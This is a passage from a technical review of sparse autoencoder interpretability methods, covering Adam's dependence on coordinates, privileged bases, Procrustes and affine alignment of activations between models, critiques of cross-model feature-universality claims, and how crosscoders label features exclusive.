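So after every step, the new weights are the old weights rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves this for stochastic gradient descent in general, and it also holds with momentum. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) contains a similar proof for logistic regression, where the initial weights are zero and so need no rotation.

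An SAE's weights start at random values, because if they were all zero no feature would ever become active. Reusing a seed on rotated activations gives the same starting weights, but at different angles to the data. If the starting distribution favours no direction, as with independent Gaussian entries, this has the same effect as changing the seed. So a simple rotate-and-retrain test would lose features even if the training method did not depend on the coordinates, and we should expect it to lose as many as retraining with a new seed does.

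### Adam's dependence on coordinates

Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. On the first step, this division leaves only the signs. If the gradient is (3, 2), Adam moves along (1, 1) (leaving out the overall minus sign). In the rotated coordinates of the example, the same gradient is (0.2, 3.6), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Undoing the rotation turns that step into (1.4, −0.2), 53 degrees from the first. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, and then undoing the change, gives the original step, because each divisor moves with its coordinate and doesn't depend on the gradient's sign.

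DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) found in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that even a small rotation can change what Adam learns. They trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane. On this task, Adam normally finds a curved boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent finds a straight one. When they rotated the data by 5.6 degrees, Adam also found a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. Earlier researchers had designed the task to bring out a difference between the optimizers, so it probably exaggerates the effect. But an SAE is also a two-layer network, and in both cases rotating the inputs amounts to rotating the weights.

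The effect on large networks seems to depend on which weights the rotation mixes. Maes and colleagues trained models with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed a small GPT-2's training by 16 per cent and a vision transformer's by 96 per cent. Rotating the weights leading into each neuron did no significant harm, but rotating those leading out of each neuron did some. Rotating an SAE's activations mixes the weights leading into each feature (its encoder row) and those leading out of it (its decoder direction). By analogy, the decoder is more likely to cause problems, though slower training doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE learns different features.

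The cleanest measurement comes from *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, August 2026). Singh reconstructed a hidden 40 × 40 matrix as the product UVᵀ of two trained matrices, using too few measurements to determine it. Rotating both matrices by the same Q, to UQ and VQ, leaves the product unchanged, so training from either starting point should give the same answer. Singh tested 12 problems with four random rotations each, and every run fitted the measurements almost perfectly.

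| Change to the starting weights | Change in Adam's solution | Change in gradient descent's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.332 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Reordering and sign flips | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Noise of relative size 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

A rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size. Reordering and sign flips moved the starting weights just as far but had no effect beyond rounding error, so the distance the weights moved does not explain the change. Adam's solutions were about equally good on average before and after rotation. The rotation only changed which of the many matrices fitting the measurements Adam reached. The experiment did not test SAEs, and it rotated coordinates inside the trained product, not the input data. But SAE training also has many nearly equivalent solutions, so the optimizer's biases can determine which one it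 reaches.

### Preprocessing and starting weights

Some researchers standardize data before training by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which breaks the rotational symmetry whichever optimizer they use. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1. Standardizing makes both variances 1, so the cloud of points is equally wide in every direction. If the researcher first rotates the activations by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 5, and standardizing shrinks them equally. The cloud is still three times as long as it is wide, so the dictionary is trained on data with a different shape.

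Subtracting the mean, or dividing all coordinates by the same number, avoids this problem. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean from the activations used for its dictionaries but does not rescale the variances.

Starting weights can also favour particular coordinates. If each entry comes from a uniform distribution, the starting vectors fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than along its axes. This effect is probably slight with hundreds of dimensions. Starting directions taken from the activations rotate with the data, so they add no such preference.

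### Privileged bases

Coordinate-dependent training matters more if the activations have unusual structure along particular coordinates. Without such structure, the original orientation is no more special than a random one. Training with Adam might still produce different features before and after a random rotation, but neither dictionary should be better on average.

*Content based privilege transformer residual streams* notes that, in theory, no coordinates should be special in a transformer's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, because rotating it together with the weights leaves the outputs the same. The argument fails inside a feedforward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) showed in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that the choice of coordinates matters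 in such layers. They rotated the inputs to a layer's nonlinearity in an image classifier, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the damage, which was similar to the damage from replacing the early layers with random ones.

The residual stream also has special coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis. By 2022, they had found coordinates in GPT models that take extreme values regardless of the input. In March 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, an Anthropic study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. A 2024 follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supported this explanation by showing that a language model with 12 million parameters developed no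 privileged basis when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

Later work suggests that Adam is part of the cause of the extreme values. *S2D* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the coordinates that Adam works in removed these values without hurting performance. However, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes transformers with modified architectures that have much smaller activations despite being trained with Adam. The extreme values therefore seem to depend on the architecture as well as the optimizer.

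Besides extreme values, another sign of a privileged basis is that single coordinates match better across models before a random rotation than after it. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They paired each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another, leaving out first tokens, whose enormous activations had inflated the results. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations than the original coordinates, so most of what the models share does not lie along single coordinates. In Pythia models, the gap grew from about 0.003 before training, which is within the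 noise, to 0.014 at the end of training.

A model can work just as well in other coordinates. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) built fixed rotations into the middle of models about the size of GPT-2 Small before training them. Across 13 different rotations, 25 runs reached the same quality. A privileged basis is therefore better understood as a by-product of training than as something the model needs.

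That trace can still affect an SAE. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a value of 1,000 and the rest are near zero. Adam can use a smaller step size for the weights attached to that coordinate. A random rotation spreads the value over all the coordinates, at about 36 each (1,000/√768), so adjusting the step size for one coordinate can no longer compensate for it. Rotation should therefore matter most in layers with extreme values.

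### Rotate, retrain, undo, match

These results suggest a control that anyone with one model and a stored set of activations can run:

1. Train several dictionaries on the original activations with different seeds, and measure the share of features that returns.
2. Draw a random rotation Q, multiply every activation by it, and train again with new seeds and the same settings.
3. Undo the rotation by multiplying each new decoder direction by Qᵀ.
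4. Match the result to an original dictionary with the same rule and threshold as in the first step.
5. Repeat with several rotations and compare the two shares.

The first share is needed because changing the seed alone loses some features, about 25 per cent in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues. If 74 per cent still returned after both rotation and a new seed, coordinates would have little overall effect. If only 60 per cent returned, about 15 per cent of the dictionary would depend on coordinates in addition to the seed. The features' descriptions are unlikely to identify which ones these are, since Paulo and Belrose found that features without a match in another run are often interpretable.

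Singh compared pairs of models that started from equivalent weights and recommends several further checks, which carry over to dictionaries:

| Run | Result if training ignores coordinates |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | every feature returns |
| Tiny noise in the starting weights | shows how far rounding errors spread |
| Coordinates reordered and signs flipped, in activations and starting weights | same as with tiny noise, even under Adam |
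| Activations and starting weights rotated together | same as with tiny noise |
| Activations rotated, new seed | same as with a new seed alone |

Rotating the starting weights along with the activations is the more sensitive test because it removes the variation between seeds. But TopK switches features on and off abruptly, so rounding errors alone could eventually lead two runs to learn different dictionaries. The run with tiny noise helps show how many features such small differences can lose. If reordering the coordinates loses more features than the noise does, the likely cause is a programming error, since neither Adam nor standardization depends on the order of the coordinates.

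The control can also test a single feature. The reappearance rates in the earlier sections all come from runs that share one set of coordinates, so a feature could return every time because Adam favours it in those coordinates. If a feature returns in 19 of 20 runs with new seeds but in only 5 of 20 runs with both new seeds and new rotations, its high reappearance rate is weak evidence about the model.

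A search of preprints since mid-2024 found no study that ran this control on language-model SAEs, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest evidence is Singh's work on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. With the Adam optimizer, rotating the starting weights changed the trained addition less than an independent random start did, both on a text task (0.28 versus 1.3) and on an arithmetic task (0.97 versus 1.4).

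If the control revealed a large loss, changing the optimizer could help locate the cause. Singh tested a version of Adam with one divisor for all the weights, which behaves the same under rotation but needed about eight times as many steps to fit the measurements. A compromise with one divisor per matrix row also had this property. The equivalent for an SAE would be one divisor for each encoder row, one for each decoder direction and one for b_dec. These divisors would depend only on gradient lengths, which do not change when the activations rotate. If features still disappeared when the activations and starting weights rotated together, and noise alone did not remove them, standardization would be the most likely cause.

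## Aligning two separately trained models

A researcher who rotates one model's activations knows the rotation and can undo it exactly. For two separately trained models, the map between them is not known in advance, because each started from its own random weights and learned its own coordinates. Researchers must estimate the map from both models' activations on the same inputs before they can compare directions. The map may fit badly, because training can give the models different content as well as different coordinates.

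### Directions without common coordinates

If two models of the same width represent exactly the same concepts but their coordinates differ by a random rotation, a feature's direction in one model is no more similar to its counterpart in the other than to a random direction. With 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia 70M, about 95 per cent of matching features would have a cosine similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. Cosine similarity is undefined between features of Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, because Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions.

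Correlating feature strengths works in any coordinates, but transferring a dictionary or a steering vector from one model to the other requires a map between their coordinates.

### Procrustes alignment

For models of equal width, the usual map is a Procrustes alignment, the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. To bring model N into the coordinates of model 0:

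1. Run both models on the same inputs and stack the activations at the chosen layer as the rows of two matrices, A_N and A_0, so that each row number refers to the same token in both.
2. Subtract each matrix's average row from all its rows.
3. Take the singular value decomposition A_Nᵀ A_0 = UΣVᵀ, which splits the product into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal matrix Σ of non-negative singular values.
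4. Set R = UVᵀ and multiply each centred activation of model N by R.
5. Do the same on inputs that played no part in the fit, and measure how close A_N R comes to A_0 there.

To see why this gives the best rotation, expand the squared distance:

‖A_N R − A_0‖² = ‖A_N‖² + ‖A_0‖² − 2 tr(Rᵀ A_Nᵀ A_0).

Only the last term depends on R. Substituting the singular value decomposition into the trace gives Σ_i σ_i q_ii, where the σ_i are the singular values and the q_ii are the diagonal entries of VᵀRᵀU. This product is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every q_ii equals 1, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

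A small example has four inputs and two dimensions:

| Input | Model 0 | Model N | Model N after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Here A_Nᵀ A_0 has the rows (4.8, −1.6) and (6.4, 1.2), and its singular values are 8 and 2. R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). R also maps directions from model 0 to model N. For example, it maps the column vector (1, 0) to R(1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8).

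The check on new inputs is necessary because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and can fit noise. Even if two sets of n activations are unrelated, with variance spread evenly over d dimensions, the best rotation produces a correlation of about 0.85√(d/n) between them on the inputs used for the fit, and about zero on new inputs. With 512 dimensions, the correlation on the fitted inputs is about 0.6 for 1,000 tokens and 0.075 for 65,536.

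Models that split text into different tokens don't have matching rows of activations. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) solved this by cutting the text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in every model, then comparing the activations at the last token of each stretch.

### Stretched directions and unequal widths

A rotation cannot change the length of a vector. Suppose model N in the example represents the content of model 0's vertical axis twice as strongly, so that inputs 3 and 4 give (−1.6, 1.2) and (1.6, −1.2). The best rotation stays the same, but it now produces (0, 2) and (0, −2) where model 0 has (0, 1) and (0, −1). The aligned activations explain only 80 per cent of model 0's variance, even though model N represents everything that model 0 does.

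An affine map, which multiplies by an unrestricted matrix W and adds a constant vector, can undo the stretch. For centred activations, least squares gives W = (A_Nᵀ A_N)⁻¹ A_Nᵀ A_0. W need not be square, so the method also works when the two models have different widths. When researchers feed the mapped activations into the other model's remaining layers, they call the method affine stitching.

Because an affine map is less constrained than a rotation, it can shrink a direction almost to nothing or change the angle between features, so two features 60 degrees apart in one model may be at a quite different angle in the other. A good affine fit therefore shows that model N's activations contain the information in model 0's, while a good rotation also shows that the two models arrange that information in the same way. The affine fit also depends on direction, since model N's activations may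 predict model 0's well even if model 0's predict model N's badly.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures agreement between two models without choosing which one to map onto the other. It first rescales each model's activations so that every direction has the same variance, then takes the singular values of A_Nᵀ A_0 computed from the rescaled activations. With suitable scaling, each singular value is a correlation between a direction in one model and a direction in the other. Rotating or stretching either model's activations leaves these correlations unchanged. However, a pair of directions with almost no variance counts as much as a pair that accounts for most of the variance in both models, so a common variant, SVCCA, discards the low-variance directions first.

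### Nine Pythia models

The most direct test of rotation on sparse dictionaries is by McCann (2026), an independent researcher. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues that separately trained models of the same architecture compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The main experiment used nine public versions of Pythia 70M, trained from different seeds. McCann trained L1 dictionaries with 4,096 features on activations from the first model, the anchor, at seven places in the network, and applied them to the other eight models, first directly and then after Procrustes alignment.

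| Measurement (range over the seven places) | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strengths in the two models | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8.3% | 15.1 to 50.8% |

Without alignment, the anchor model's dictionary did worse than predicting the mean at every layer from the third onward. McCann found the same pattern in a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. Across five toy models with independent starting weights, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before alignment and between 0.965 and 0.987 after.

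These results establish that using a dictionary on another model without alignment is a bad idea, and that one rotation repairs most of the reconstruction. McCann concludes from this that dictionaries are universal up to a rotation, but the correlations count against this. If the models had the same features in rotated coordinates, a feature would have nearly the same strength on each token in both models, and the correlations would be close to 1. At the best of the seven places, about half the features still had a correlation of 0.5 or less. McCann attributes the shortfall to a small remainder that a rotation cannot capture, but with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44, the remainder is not small.

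### Reconstruction without correspondence

High explained variance and low correlations are compatible because a dictionary can reconstruct activations it has no special relation to. McCann gave the toy model's dictionaries random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they explained 94 to 98 per cent of its variance. The noise contains no brackets and corresponds to no token, but the dictionaries reconstruct it nearly as well as the aligned activations of another model (97.6 to 99.0 per cent in the group of toy models used for this comparison).

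McCann uses the noise to show how badly the unaligned dictionaries fail, but it also shows that the recovery in explained variance after alignment proves little. A Procrustes rotation brings the high-variance directions of one model onto those of the other, and that alone may be enough to produce the recovery. One control would be to rotate model N's principal components onto model 0's in order of variance, without using the pairing of tokens. If explained variance recovered just as well, the recovery would not be evidence about features.

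The comparison also needs a control for the mean. McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation but does not describe centring them for the unaligned test. If the two models' average activations differ, that difference alone can push a dictionary's score far below zero, and subtracting the averages would fix this without any rotation.

The preprint also doesn't report the distance between the rotated activations and the anchor's own activations on the same tokens. This distance, which Procrustes alignment minimises, is the most direct measurement of the fit. The preprint instead gives the dictionary's score on the rotated activations. It doesn't describe a check on held-out inputs either, though overfitting the rotation is probably a minor worry with 65,536 Pythia tokens.

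Another result from the toy models is evidence that they don't differ only by a rotation. McCann aligned their weights as well as possible, removed each of ten components from one model, and used the effects to predict what removing the same components would do in the others. The predicted and measured effects had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. If the models differed only by a rotation, the correlation would be 1, because removing a component has the same effect on a model's outputs in any coordinates. McCann nevertheless presents the low correlations as a reason to look for a rotation. The alignment may have paired some of the attention heads wrongly, which would explain part of the shortfall.

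### Decoder directions that should not match

McCann also trained dictionaries on the other Pythia models and compared decoder directions without applying any rotation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the similarity between a feature and its best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this as evidence that the decoders match and only the encoders use rotated coordinates.

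The two findings conflict. Under a random rotation, a feature and its counterpart would have a similarity near 0. The closest of 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.16, so something other than shared features must account for the 0.91.

The most likely explanation is that all the dictionaries started from the same random weights and training barely moved their decoders. This is a conjecture, because McCann does not state the starting weights, but the training was brief. The Pythia dictionaries were limited to 65,536 tokens of text, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. McCann reports that training all of them took about three hours on a consumer graphics card. With nine models and seven places, that is under three minutes per dictionary.

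A dictionary with eight times as many directions as dimensions can rebuild activations reasonably well even if the directions are nearly random, provided the encoder learns suitable strengths. Shi and colleagues' finding that near-random dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones is consistent with this. It would explain why the decoders match but the encoders differ, if training left the decoders near a common starting point and mainly changed the encoders.

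Two dictionaries trained on the same model usually agree less than this. In an EleutherAI experiment, two TopK dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order, but from different starting weights, shared only about 53 per cent of their features. McCann's L1 dictionaries and lower threshold both favour higher overlap, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, it would be odd for dictionaries from different models to agree more than dictionaries from the same model.

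Retraining with a different seed for each dictionary would show whether the starting weights are the cause. If they are, the average best similarity should fall towards 0.16. A quicker check is to count how many matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen with independent starting weights.

The same puzzle appears in the toy models. With 512 features in 64 dimensions, a feature's best match by chance would typically have a similarity of about 0.37, and fewer than 1 per cent of features would have a match above 0.5. McCann found that 98 per cent had a match above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.89.

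### How random the rotation is

In the forum version of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asked readers to scrutinise one claim above all: that the fitted rotations look like uniform random draws from all possible rotations. Part of the evidence is their distance from the identity matrix I, which is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R).

The trace of a random rotation is usually within 2 of zero, so in 512 dimensions the distance should be close to √1024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99 over 56 rotations, with the middle 80 per cent between 31.94 and 32.03. These measurements rule out the models having 50 directions in common and the rest at random, which would give a distance of about 30.4.

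McCann also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the eigenvalues of the rotations with those of random ones. The eigenvalues lie on a circle, and their angles show how far R turns vectors in different planes. The test found no difference (p = 1.000), but it has little power to detect one. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place and the last to the front has eigenvalues evenly spaced around the circle, and its distance from I is exactly 32. It would pass both the eigenvalue test and the distance test, although it isn't random. McCann excluded simple reorderings by showing that the nearest one lies 29.6 away. But the same shift along other perpendicular axes would pass that test as well, and it would have the same eigenvalues, because they don't depend on which directions are mapped to which.

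Eigenvalues of random rotations repel one another, so they spread out more evenly than independent values. This makes the test almost unable to reject, so a p-value of 1.000 is not a sign of a perfect match. For samples of this size, independent values from the same distribution would typically give a test statistic of about 0.013, while McCann's was 0.0027.

Some of the apparent randomness may also come from directions in which the activations hardly vary. McCann compared two checkpoints from one training run of the toy model. At the embedding layer, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity I, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation. Yet the earlier dictionary still explained at least 90 per cent of the variance without any rotation. The embeddings combine nine meaningful tokens with six positional numbers, so they fill at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The activations do not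 determine how R acts on the remaining 49 or more.

Models start training from random weights, so it is reasonable to expect the rotation between two of them to be roughly random. It is probably not exactly random, because de Varda and colleagues found that single coordinates match slightly better across models than they do after a random rotation. McCann's tests would not detect an effect that small.

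### Steering vectors and checkpoints

If a rotation relates two models, it should also map steering vectors from one to the other. McCann built three steering vectors on the anchor Pythia model, for sentiment, preference between names, and the size of numbers, and added them to the other models without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the anchor's. McCann calls this inverted transfer and recommends rotating the vectors before adding them to another model.

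The label is misleading because the measure used on Pythia, the KL divergence between predictions with and without steering, is never negative and so cannot show that an effect has reversed. There is also no reason to expect a random rotation to reverse the effect, since it would turn the sentiment vector into a direction with no particular relation to sentiment. Steering with that direction may well disrupt predictions more. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help. McCann reports no results for rotated vectors, and the forum post lists their success as a prediction.

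In the toy models with shared input and output weights, some vectors transferred better than others. A vector that shifted the bracket depth worked about equally well in other models, presumably because the shared weights fix what that direction means. A vector that suppressed the signal for invalid sequences needed roughly four times the dose in other models. A third vector lowered accuracy by 0.183 in other models at a dose that had no effect in the model it came from.

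Coordinates can also change during a single training run. McCann took a dictionary trained on layer 3 of one Pythia model at step 3,000 and applied it to the same layer at step 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 before alignment and 0.73 after, compared with 0.907 for the dictionary on its own checkpoint. The rotation was 16.81 away from the identity matrix, which McCann describes as about half of the possible change. This distance corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, or an angle of about 44 degrees. McCann warns that the result comes from one model, one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

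McCann proposes rejecting the rotation account if, for some pair of models above 10 billion parameters, alignment does not raise explained variance. This test is too easy to pass, because matching the high-variance directions would usually be enough. A harder test would require the strengths of individual features to agree between the two models on new text.

### Feature universality across models

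McCann describes earlier comparisons of dictionaries across models as relying almost entirely on decoder similarity. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activation strengths correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two decoders, without comparing raw directions between the models.

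The two models' features were compared with two measures that rotations don't affect. The first was SVCCA, applied to the decoder directions instead of activations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Shuffling which features were matched across the models and measuring again gave a chance level.

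The middle layers agreed best. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, against less than 0.001. Groups of features about one subject also scored far above chance in most cases:

| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M, paired | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, paired | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
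| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Country features in the Gemma models were the exception, with a p-value of 0.07. Shuffled scores are higher for small groups (Pythia had 24 emotion features and 228 time features), so scores in different rows are not quite comparable.

These scores usually cover only the 20 per cent or so of feature pairs that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues dropped features that respond mainly to punctuation or spacing, dropped pairs with no shared word among their five top tokens, and in the main results allowed each feature only one partner. They matched features on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, where a feature active on one token in a thousand appears 20 to 30 times. The results are good evidence that some features have counterparts in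 the other model, arranged in a similar way, but they don't show that the features left out are exclusive to one model.

The RSA score is also relevant to McCann's claim. A rotation preserves every distance, so it would give correctly paired features a score of 1, far above the measured 0.195. Noise may explain some of the gap, because most features are nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes their distances almost equal and their ranking sensitive to noise. Still, the score provides no evidence that one model's features are a rigid copy of the other's.

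McCann cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who used affine maps to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. Initializing a large model's SAE from a small model's substantially reduced the computation needed. A transferred SAE can be a useful starting point for training without being a working dictionary, and Ognev and colleagues measured how far a linear map falls short of producing a working one.

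Researchers trained one dictionary for four base models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one set of features, so feature 500, for example, has to work for all four. The dictionary is trained so that each model's feature strengths can reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 per token were the same in all four. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in different models was 0.785, and the researchers report that correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between features matched across separately trained dictionaries.

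They then froze the dictionary and attached further models in three ways: fitting a linear map to one of the original models, training only a new decoder, and training both a new encoder and a new decoder. The table gives the explained variance for each attached model as a share of what a dictionary trained for that model alone achieves.

| Model attached | Method | Share of dedicated explained variance | Median correlation of strengths |
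|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (left out of training) | linear alignment | 0.692 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 (left out of training) | new decoder only | 0.795 | not reported |
| Gemma 3 (left out of training) | new encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | linear alignment | 0.670 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | new decoder only | 0.881 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 2B | new encoder and decoder | 0.972 | 0.784 |

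Feature strengths agree fairly well after linear alignment, but about a third of the achievable reconstruction is lost, which is the reverse of McCann's pattern. The models come from different families, so they presumably differ in more than coordinates, and the dictionary's features were trained to be common to several models. Together, the two studies give good reason to report reconstruction and the correlation of strengths separately, since either can be high without the other.

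Two models can activate a feature on the same inputs but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues also scored features on how well they capture patterns in the input and how they affect the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48, which the researchers call partial functional alignment.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model largely keeps the base model's coordinates. The base model's dictionary therefore has a fair chance of working on the fine-tuned model without alignment. McCann cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries usually transfer between base and chat models with only light further training. The two distant Pythia checkpoints show that coordinates are not always preserved, though the 140,000 steps of pretraining between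 them changed the model far more than most fine-tuning would.

Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on a group of models that included the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, froze it, and then attached Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. With the frozen dictionary, the instruct model reached 1.006 times the explained variance it had with its own dedicated dictionary. This supports reusing the base model's feature descriptions, but it doesn't show that the coordinates stayed the same, because the researchers trained a new encoder and decoder for the instruct model.

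For a particular pair of models, applying the base dictionary in stages is more informative than going straight to an alignment:

| Lowest stage that restores explained variance on new text | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| base dictionary, unchanged | the model inherited its coordinates |
| correcting for the difference in average activation | fine-tuning added a constant shift |
| rotation | the coordinates drifted |
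| affine map | fine-tuning stretched some directions |
| retraining the dictionary | the activations contain something the base dictionary cannot represent |

Aligning a model with its fine-tuned version before comparing their raw directions can hide a real change. If fine-tuning rotated the direction that represents refusal by 30 degrees, an auditor would want to know, but a rotation fitted to the fine-tuned activations might reverse that change. Two separately trained models have to be aligned before their directions can be compared, because their raw directions have no common reference.

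A base dictionary can explain almost all the variance in a fine-tuned model's activations and still miss an important new direction. If fine-tuning adds a direction that holds 0.1 per cent of the variance and the dictionary ignores it completely, explained variance falls by only 0.001, which is less than the difference between many training runs. To find such a direction, researchers have to examine the dictionary's reconstruction errors and the inputs that produce them.

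## How a crosscoder labels a feature exclusive, and how the label goes wrong

A crosscoder trains one dictionary on two models at once, so researchers don't have to match features between separate dictionaries afterwards. Each feature has a single strength, which both models' reconstructions use, and two decoder directions, one for each model. If one direction shrinks to almost zero during training, the feature contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction, and researchers label it exclusive to the other model. With the original training method, this can happen even when both models represent the concept. As a result, many of the labels are wrong.

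### One strength, two decoder directions

Call the models A and B, where A is the base model if B is its fine-tuned version. The researcher runs both on the same text and records hᴬ and hᴮ, their activations at a chosen layer on the same token. The encoder has one row per feature for each model, and it computes the feature's strength from both activations:

z_i = max(0, w_iᴬ · hᴬ + w_iᴮ · hᴮ + b_enc,i)

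Two decoders then use the same strengths to rebuild the two activations:

ĥᴬ = Σ z_i e_iᴬ + b_decᴬ

ĥᴮ = Σ z_i e_iᴮ + b_decᴮ

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Anthropic, gives the training loss as

L = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖e_iᴬ‖ + ‖e_iᴮ‖).

An ordinary L1 dictionary keeps its decoder directions at length 1. A crosscoder lets the lengths vary because the comparison between models depends on them, so its penalty multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder lengths.

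Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it pushes short directions all the way to zero. An SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead use the length of the joined direction, √(‖e_iᴬ‖² + ‖e_iᴮ‖²). For a feature with lengths of 1 in B and 0.1 in A, the sum is 1.1 and the joined length is about 1.005. Removing the short direction lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joined length by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that penalizing the joined length produces no exclusive features, so the number of exclusive labels depends on the penalty as well as on the models.

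### From two lengths to a label

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths on a scale from 0 to 1:

ρ_i = ½ (1 + (‖e_iᴮ‖ − ‖e_iᴬ‖) / max(‖e_iᴬ‖, ‖e_iᴮ‖)).

It is 0 if B's direction has no length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 1 if A's direction has no length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use these cut-offs:

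| Relative decoder norm | Shorter direction as a share of the longer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | at most 20% | exclusive to A |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | at least 80% | shared |
| 0.9 to 1 | at most 20% | exclusive to B |
| anything else | between 20% and 80% | none |

A feature labeled exclusive may therefore still contribute a little to the other model. The shared label doesn't depend on the angle between a feature's two directions, so a feature can count as shared even if they are perpendicular.

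Rotating one model's activations leaves the relative decoder norm unchanged because, as with an SAE, rotating that model's encoder rows and decoder directions to match gives the same strengths, lengths and loss. Researchers can therefore train a crosscoder on two separately trained models without first estimating a Procrustes alignment. (Adam may still reach different features in the new coordinates.)

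Rescaling one model's activations can make a shared feature look exclusive. If someone multiplies all of B's activations by 5, B's decoder directions must become five times as long to rebuild them. A feature with equal lengths then moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and is labeled "exclusive to B", although B represents exactly what it did before. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model had larger activations, which moved the scores of shared features slightly above 0.5. Dividing each model's activations by their average length before training the crosscoder would remove an overall difference in scale, but not a difference that affects only some directions.

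### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the relative decoder norms formed three clusters, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Few features lay between the clusters, so the labels looked natural.

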